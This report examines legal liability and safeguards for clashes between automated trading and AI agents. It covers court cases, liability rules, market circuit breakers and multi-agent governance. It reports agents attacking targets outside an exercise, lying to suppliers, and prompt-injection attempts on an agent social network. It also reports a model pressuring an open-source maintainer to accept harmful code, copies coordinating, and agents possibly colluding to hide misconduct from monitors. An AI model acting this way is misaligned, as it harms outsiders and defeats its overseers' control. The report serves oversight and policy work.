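The developer is furthest from the harm, because it made a general-purpose model and didn't choose to connect that model to a security product or point it at the hospital. If the model had safeguards against attacking outsiders and the vendor removed them, most of the developer's responsibility passes to the vendor.

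A developer's knowledge of the risk could change this. In the network exercises run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, attacking agents that met a strong defence sometimes switched to targets outside the exercise. A developer that had seen its model do the same in testing and sold it without a warning could not say that the harm was unforeseeable.

The hospital is also partly to blame, because it left the server badly secured. In most US states, a court could reduce the hospital's compensation for that. The patient did nothing wrong, so the patient's compensation shouldn't be reduced.

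### Trades at 250 times the market price

Courts have already had to decide what people owe each other when their programs make a disastrous deal. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it by computer.

Quoine's own program normally supplied most of the offers on the exchange, using prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which lost access to those prices. As offers ran out, the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers who might be unable to repay their loans. It automatically closed their positions by buying the cryptocurrency ether at the best price available.

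B2C2 offered the best price available. Its software needed a price even when the exchange had few orders, so its programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for 3,093 bitcoin.

Quoine noticed the trades the next day and reversed them. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms described completed trades as irreversible. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 must have known it.

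Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place overnight, so the Singapore Court of Appeal examined what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the software until the programs made the contract. The majority asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and protect the company if something unexpected happened, and they ruled against Quoine.

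The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which in law wasn't a mistake about the price. A mistake about the circumstances of a deal doesn't normally cancel it.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened. Boonen had shown what he thought the next morning, when he sent an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", and saw no reason why using them should bind people to an obvious error.

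The majority's rule makes automated trades more certain and gives exchanges a reason to maintain their software and write clear terms. Mance's rule makes it less profitable to place absurd offers in case someone else's program fails. The majority also limited that tactic by denying protection to traders who learn of a fault and let the program run to exploit it, or who deliberately avoid finding out.

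The majority's test suits B2C2's software because the software was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, and Boonen had typed in the price himself. If a language model had chosen the price, there might be no programmer whose knowledge would settle the case. The model's developer would know nothing about the trade, and the trader might have told the model only to "make a profit". Mance's test would still work, because it doesn't depend on finding the person who chose the price.

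### The brothers who tricked the trading bots

In a US case, unlike the one in Singapore, one side had set out to exploit the other's programs. Prosecutors said that in April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, lured trading bots into a trap on the Ethereum network and took about $25 million in 12 seconds. They exploited a flaw in MEV-Boost, software used by most of the computers that check new Ethereum transactions.

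The bots were themselves making money in a questionable way, using what traders call a sandwich attack, which 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026) describes. When a bot detects that a customer is about to buy, it buys first, which raises the price the customer pays, and then sells as soon as the customer's trade has gone through. If it buys 100 tokens at $100 each and sells them at $103, it makes $300. The brothers argued that taking money from such traders was fair game in an unregulated market, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers’ Trial Puts Focus on ‘Wild West of Crypto’* (2025).

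The jury couldn't agree on a verdict. Bloomberg Law's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025) reports that prosecutors asked for a second trial. But on 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* explains that prosecutors had charged them with wire fraud and related crimes but hadn't shown that they made any false statement that mattered. Clarke added that the trades didn't take place "on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct".

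The ruling doesn't make tricking bots legal in general. Clarke said she was not deciding whether the brothers had behaved morally or had broken some other law. Regulated markets often have rules against misleading orders, which allowed US authorities to prosecute Navinder Sarao for placing orders he meant to cancel. An agent that lies in words, as some of the vending agents did to their suppliers, makes the kind of false statement that was missing from the brothers' case, but prosecutors would still have to show that a person intended the fraud.

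In both cases, the side whose program behaved foolishly lost, and the court looked at whether a person had relevant knowledge or had made a false statement. That approach has worked so far because people designed the important moves, but it will be less useful when agents devise their own.

### The rules that already apply

#### Contracts

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract with each other "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A company therefore can't escape a bad bargain just by saying its agent acted alone.

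The Act helps a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave no chance to correct it. It has no similar rule for dealings between two programs, so a US court would have to apply the ordinary law of mistake, as the court in Singapore did.

#### Negligence and strict liability

Bystanders such as the hospital have no contract with either side, so they have to rely on other law. A negligence claim requires them to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would. One way US courts have judged this since the 1940s is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent.

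Suppose the parcel company now allows its agent only to block suspicious senders from its own network. This is lawful, but a wrong block could still do harm, for example by stopping a hospital from ordering an urgent delivery. If the agent waits for a person to check each block, the share of wrong blocks falls from 2% to 0.2%. Each wrong block does $1 million of harm to outsiders on average, so checking prevents $18,000 of harm per block (1.8% × $1 million). Waiting lets attackers do $10,000 more damage to the company, but this is less than the harm prevented, so the company should wait.

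Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness. US courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to some defective products. They haven't generally treated running software as unusually dangerous, so the company in the hospital case probably wouldn't face strict liability for using the agent.

#### Defective products in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI. Victims have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their harm, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

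Several of its rules suit contests between machines. A manufacturer owes the same compensation even if a third party also contributed to the harm, for example by exploiting a security flaw. If two manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either. And if a manufacturer fails to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

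But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury and damage to private property. If the hospital case happened in the EU, the injured patient could sue the vendor, but the hospital couldn't use the directive to recover its costs. The directive also targets manufacturers and sellers rather than users, so the parcel company wouldn't usually be liable under it unless it had substantially modified the product.

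#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for developers and deployers but gives victims no right to compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to sue over harm from AI but withdrew it in 2025. A company's breach of the AI Act may still help a victim show that the company was negligent.

The Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Deployers must follow the instructions, keep logs for at least six months and assign competent people to supervise the systems. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

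A security agent might never be subject to the Act's rules for high-risk systems. AI that controls the safety of critical infrastructure counts as high-risk, but according to the Act's preamble, components used only for cybersecurity do not. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The parcel company's vendor and the developer of the underlying model could therefore face quite different rules for the same agent.

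### Who should pay?

Liability rules also affect whether agents hold back. The table shows the parcel company's average gain or loss per block, compared with waiting for a check and owing nothing.

| Rule | Block at once | Wait for a check | Cheaper for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | +$10,000 | $0 | Block at once |
| Liability only for fault | −$10,000 | $0 | Wait |
| Strict liability for the deployer | −$10,000 | −$2,000 | Wait |
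| Cost split equally with another party | $0 | −$1,000 | Block at once |
| Compulsory insurance, same premium for everyone | +$10,000 minus premium | $0 minus premium | Block at once |
| Compulsory insurance, premium matches the risk | −$10,000 | −$2,000 | Wait |

The fault rule works here only on the table's assumption that a court would consider it careless to block without checking. Judges may not know what a careful agent would have done in half a second, and if every company's agent blocks without checking, doing so may come to look reasonable. Under this rule, victims of the remaining 0.2% of mistakes get nothing, because the company took proper care.

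Strict liability avoids both problems. It also makes the company consider how often to use the agent, since even careful use costs it $2,000 per block. But it restrains only those whom victims can find and sue. Criminals will attack as much as before, while a defender that fears paying for every mistake may respond too weakly. That is less of a worry if the law still lets defenders block attacks cheaply on their own networks and mainly discourages riskier responses.

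Sharing the cost of harm can weaken the incentive to hold back. If the company pays for only half of the harm, checking saves it $9,000, less than the $10,000 cost of waiting. Two companies whose agents are fighting could both reason this way. A court could avoid this by dividing the cost according to how much each side's conduct added to the risk. A company that refused to check would then pay for most of the extra harm.

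Under full joint liability, the victim can collect full damages from any one of the responsible parties, who may then try to recover part of the money from the others. If the company shares liability with an attacker who has vanished, it pays the whole cost and has the same reason to wait as under strict liability. This protects victims but encourages them to sue the richest party, which may be the model developer even if its share of the fault is small. Developers might respond by restricting their models so much that defenders can't use them, as happened when commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on it.

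Compulsory insurance solves the separate problem of companies that can't pay. If the parcel company has only $200,000, it can't lose more than that, so even under strict liability a 2% risk costs it an expected $4,000, and it will save money by blocking at once. Insurance makes sure there is money for the victim, but as the table shows, it encourages restraint only if insurers charge more for riskier settings.

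Insurers would struggle to set those prices because they have few past cases to learn from, and an agent's behaviour can change whenever its developer updates the model. If thousands of customers use the same model, one mistake could also lead to thousands of claims on the same day. Some of the worst conflicts may remain uninsured, because Lloyd's of London has required its insurers since 2023 to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from standard cyber policies.

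A reasonable approach would make the deployer strictly liable to outsiders when its agent acts beyond the deployer's own network, require the deployer to carry enough insurance to cover that liability, and let it recover money from a vendor or developer that was at fault. A harmed outsider, such as a hospital, would then have one obvious company to sue, and the companies that understand the technology could dispute among themselves who caused the harm. Within the deployer's own network, where defenders need to respond quickly and usually do less harm to outsiders, it is easier to justify holding the deployer liable only if it was at fault.

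### When the records are missing

All of these rules depend on victims being able to prove their case. In the example, strict liability gives the company a reason to wait only if victims can do so more than about 56% of the time ($10,000 ÷ $18,000). If half of all victims never find out whose agent harmed them, blocking at once becomes the cheaper choice again.

Both cryptocurrency cases left unusually good evidence. Quoine's records showed each trade, and B2C2's code contained the price that led to the dispute. In the other case, Ethereum keeps a public record of every transaction. In the hospital case, by contrast, the criminals may have wiped the server, and the parcel company may have recorded that its agent disabled a machine but not why.

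Even good logs may not show who acted first. If two agents exchange ten moves a second and their owners' clocks differ by three seconds, the order of about 30 moves is uncertain. Running the agents again may not help, because a language model can respond differently to the same situation. Investigators therefore need the instructions, model version and reasoning recorded at the time. Logs also don't always identify an agent's owner, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the attack on its network.

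Liability can discourage companies from keeping records, since a detailed log may be the best evidence against them. The EU directive's presumption reduces this problem for manufacturers, because they can lose a case by withholding evidence. Courts could treat deployers similarly by presuming that an agent caused the harm if its deployer should have kept logs and didn't.

A presumption doesn't help when nobody knows who the owner is. In Britain, a fund paid for by motor insurers compensates people injured by untraced drivers. If insurance for agents became compulsory, a similar fund could compensate a patient harmed by an agent that nobody can identify, but it would not deter that agent's owner.

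## Which rules and safeguards can keep these contests within bounds?

Compensation comes only after the harm, and victims may get nothing if they can't trace the agent's owner. Safeguards can limit the harm no matter who causes it. Stock markets have used automatic safeguards the longest, and US regulators introduced them after the crash of October 1987.

### Halts, price bands and checks on orders

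The broadest safeguard is the market-wide circuit breaker, which halts trading in all US shares at once. According to the SEC's guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. If it reaches 20%, the markets close for the day. The two shorter halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the normal close.

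Price bands protect individual shares. The SEC allowed trials of trading halts for individual shares in June 2010, a month after the flash crash, and approved price bands in May 2012, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. Each band surrounds the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $100 and the band is 5%, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Because the average follows the price, a band slows a share's fall but doesn't limit how far it can eventually go. A similar band would probably have blocked the cryptocurrency trades in Singapore at 250 times the market price.

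Each firm runs pre-trade checks on its orders before they reach an exchange. Under a rule the SEC adopted in November 2010, brokers must have controls that block mistaken orders and orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker, handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 small customer orders.

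According to the SEC's order against Knight, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied new software to only seven of the firm's eight order-sending servers. The eighth still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched that program on, so the program started again. Knight had since moved the function that tracked when an order was complete, so the old program kept buying and selling.

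Several safeguards could have caught the error:

- Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about it. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
- Knight capped the prices its orders could pay or accept, but the cap didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had.
- The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million, but passing it didn't stop new orders.

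Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both the shares it bought and those it sold without owning them. If these positions grew at a steady pace, they passed the $2 million limit in under a second. Knight might have needed a higher limit to avoid false alarms, but even a $200 million limit would have stopped the orders in under 90 seconds. At the same rate of loss, the error would then have cost about $14 million.

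A market-wide halt probably wouldn't have helped, because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others, which pushed prices in both directions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Courthouse News reports that the case against Knight was the SEC's first under the 2010 rule. The fine was less than 3% of the loss, so the risk of such a loss already gave Knight a much stronger reason than the fine to install an automatic stop. Knight had position limits and a risk-monitoring screen, but both relied on a person to notice the problem and act.

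### Do halts calm markets?

A trading halt gives people time to check the news, find mistakes and decide whether prices have fallen too far. But the expectation of a halt can also cause the panic that the halt is meant to prevent, a problem economists call the magnet effect. If the index is down 6% and investors fear a halt at 7%, those who want to sell have a reason to do it immediately. Their sales push the index closer to 7%, which gives others the same reason to sell.

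Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of a market with a circuit breaker. In the model, as prices approach the limit that triggers a halt, they become much more volatile and trading surges, which makes a halt more likely. They report that market data support these predictions.

The US has few real examples to test this on. Its market-wide halt took effect once before 2020, in October 1997, and then on four days in March 2020, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, studied the March halts and found that selling pressure eased afterwards and that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of the magnet effect. The federation's members run the halts, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

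*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also concludes that the March halts helped. Prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, but investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

China had a worse experience on 4 and 7 January 2016. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the country's trading halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility. One plausible reason is the spacing of the limits. China paused trading after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%, so after the first pause, investors could expect to lose their chance to sell if prices fell another two percentage points. The US limits leave six percentage points between the first halt and the second, and the second lasts only 15 minutes.

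The evidence gives some support to short, widely spaced halts and suggests that closing a market early in a fall is risky, but four halts during one month of a pandemic can't settle the question.

AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect, because they can calculate how close a halt is and sell within moments. Reid and colleagues recommend that online marketplaces keep the triggers of their circuit breakers secret so that agents can't exploit them. But agents may work out the triggers from experience, and honest users would find it harder to plan around rules they can't see.

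### Who has the power to stop both sides?

Trading halts work in stock markets because exchanges can stop buyers and sellers at the same time. They also work across exchanges because the exchanges have agreed to the same rules. According to JD Supra, when US stock markets halt, trading in US stock-index futures halts too, and resumes only when the stock markets do.

Pre-trade checks are easier to adapt to other settings because a company can limit its own agents without anyone's cooperation, but those limits don't restrain its rivals' agents.

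Reid and colleagues classify groups of agents into three tiers, which show who can take each measure. The pair of interacting agents with the least governance in common determines the group's tier.

| Measure | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share rules | Nobody governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate and spending limits | The organisation limits every agent | The shared system limits everyone | Each deployer limits its own agents |
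| Verified identity | The organisation issues it | A shared registry links agents to their principals | Voluntary, with no widely trusted issuer |
| Choice of counterparties | Only the organisation's own agents | Members who have accepted the rules | Each deployer sets its own policy |
| Logs | One complete record | Members sign their parts of a shared record | Each deployer sees only its own side |
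| Testing with other agents | Test the whole system | Test jointly | Test against stand-ins |
| Conflicting orders | A manager decides | An agreed arbitrator decides | Each agent can ask only its own principal |

### When one organisation governs every agent

An organisation that controls all the agents can limit how many requests they make, how much they spend and how many copies of themselves they start. Reid and colleagues also recommend giving agents an expiry time and ensuring that shutting down one agent also shuts down any it has started. Knight's loss is good evidence for automatic limits. But these limits can block urgent work as well as harmful activity, so a tight limit might stop a security agent in the middle of an attack.

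Logs should identify each running copy of an agent, since copies of the same model may act differently. A complete log shows what each agent did, but it may not show whom to blame, because sometimes the agents' actions are each reasonable but harmful together.

People also need the power to stop agents. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and a Claude agent looking for it created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The search ended only when a person stepped in.

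Asking a person to approve everything isn't practical either. Suppose 20 agents each ask for approval every five minutes during an eight-hour day, and each request takes two minutes to check. The 1,920 requests would keep eight reviewers busy all day. If the agents need approval only for the riskiest tenth of these requests, one reviewer can manage. Reviewers may still start approving requests out of habit, so Reid and colleagues suggest slipping in known errors to see how many the reviewers catch.

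When agents have conflicting orders, as the three Claude agents that fought over a server did, the organisation can have a manager decide. This works only if the agents recognise the conflict and stop until the manager has decided.

### When several organisations share rules

In a marketplace or shared computer system, a company that restrains its own agents may lose to the others. Suppose ten companies each run one agent on a shared service that can handle 100 requests a minute and chooses which ones to handle at random. If each agent sends 100 requests a minute, each gets about 10 through. If one company cuts its agent to 10 requests a minute, that agent gets about one through. But if the service limits all ten agents to 10 requests a minute, each gets all 10 through and no agent has to retry.

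Reid and colleagues therefore want the shared system to enforce limits on everyone. They cite research by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, which found that people can preserve shared resources when they have monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rise with repeated offences. Quotas should work on agents too, because software can refuse any request above the limit. Penalties are less certain to work. An agent has no job or money of its own to lose, so penalties have to fall on its principal, the person or organisation it acts for.

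A marketplace can also make every agent wait before a deal takes effect. Like batch auctions on a stock exchange, this slows everybody equally, so nobody falls behind by being careful.

A marketplace can penalize misconduct only if it knows whose agent did what. A shared registry can link each agent to its principal, and members can sign the records of their own agents' actions so that nobody can secretly change them later. But a member can sign a false record. Members also have little reason to report collusion that earns them money, so the rules have to make them share their logs.

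Even honest agents can misunderstand each other. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer's agent orders 18 units of coffee for delivery on "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates on 3 July. Both agents could catch the mistake by stating the full terms before they commit.

A company might tell its purchasing agent it may spend $20,000, then lower the limit to $10,000 during the negotiations. If the agent checked its limit only at the start, it could agree to a price above the new one. Checking again before signing would prevent this, and a cancellation period would let the company undo the deal. If the two sides still disagree, an arbitrator named in the marketplace's rules can decide. But arbitrators work at human speed, so the supplier may have shipped the goods before they rule.

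A marketplace that earns a commission on every sale also has a reason not to slow trading down, as stock exchanges do. Shared rules therefore depend on how much pressure members, customers and regulators can put on the operator.

### When nobody governs

On the open internet, a company can't make strangers' agents follow any rules. Reid and colleagues advise it to assume that any agent it meets may be hostile, even one that has been helpful so far. The company can decide in advance which agents to deal with, how much to risk with each and when to walk away. It should also check any information it gets from other agents and online tools, and never treat their text as instructions.

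This caution is reasonable. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow. The figure doesn't measure how many succeeded.

The safest approach is to give an agent a narrow job and few powers. A customer-service agent that can only look up orders can't do much damage if somebody tricks it. It also can't arrange a refund, so the company gives up some of the benefit of having an agent.

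Identity is harder to establish among AI agents. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, or one for every 88 agents. A person who runs dozens of agents can have them praise one another until a dishonest seller looks trustworthy. Bans also do little, because a banned person can return under a new name.

Technical standards for verified identity already exist, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted organisation that issues identities to agents. Payment companies have partly filled this gap. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a system in Australia that lets shops and banks see when an agent is making a purchase. The system works because Mastercard can set rules for everyone on its network, which in effect moves those purchases into the middle tier.

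Verified identity is useful mainly because it lets companies refuse to deal with unidentified agents, or limit what those agents can do. This also shuts out honest people who run their own agents without a verified identity. Verification doesn't make an agent honest, and criminals won't register the agents they use for attacks.

No single operator can halt a failure that spreads across many platforms. Reid and colleagues add that an operator that tried might lack legal protection if the halt disrupted other people's business. Two armies in a crisis have a similar problem, since the promises states have made so far don't give anyone the power to stop both sides. If two principals' orders conflict, an agent can pause and ask its own principal, but the other agent may carry on in the meantime.

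### Testing against other agents before release

Deployers can learn how an agent treats rivals before it meets real ones. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually allowing the system to do things that could cause harm. This advice is for organisations that control all the agents involved.

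When an agent will interact with other organisations' agents, the 2026 report recommends testing it jointly with those organisations. If that isn't possible, a company can build stand-ins for the outside agents or use copies of its own. Copies are easy to make, but they may share the agent's blind spots, as copies of KataGo did. People hired to attack the agent may find weaknesses that the copies miss.

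Even these tests can't prove that an unfamiliar agent is safe, because it may behave well only during testing. Test results also go out of date as rivals change their agents.

Developers appear to do much less testing than this, judging by what they publish. Anderson found almost nothing in the safety documents for new models beyond Vending-Bench Arena and a few basic tests of Claude Opus 5. Private tests may go further, but outsiders can't check them.

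The Arena shows how models treat rivals when money is at stake, but Andon Labs' published results often cover only five or six games per model. If a type of misconduct never appears in six games, it could still occur in up to 39% of games, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 games without a case.

Independent testers sometimes find problems that tests of single agents would miss. Anderson describes a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. Copies of the model in separate test runs also coordinated through public code repositories, which a tester who looked at each run alone could have missed.

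Anderson doubts that developers can solve the problem by adding another AI model to watch for misconduct during training. If misconduct still earns high rewards, the agents have a reason to hide it better, or even to collude to conceal it. Anderson also wants monitors to come from a different model family than the agents they watch, so that the same flaw is less likely to affect both. Monitors are usually different models already, but seldom from a different family.
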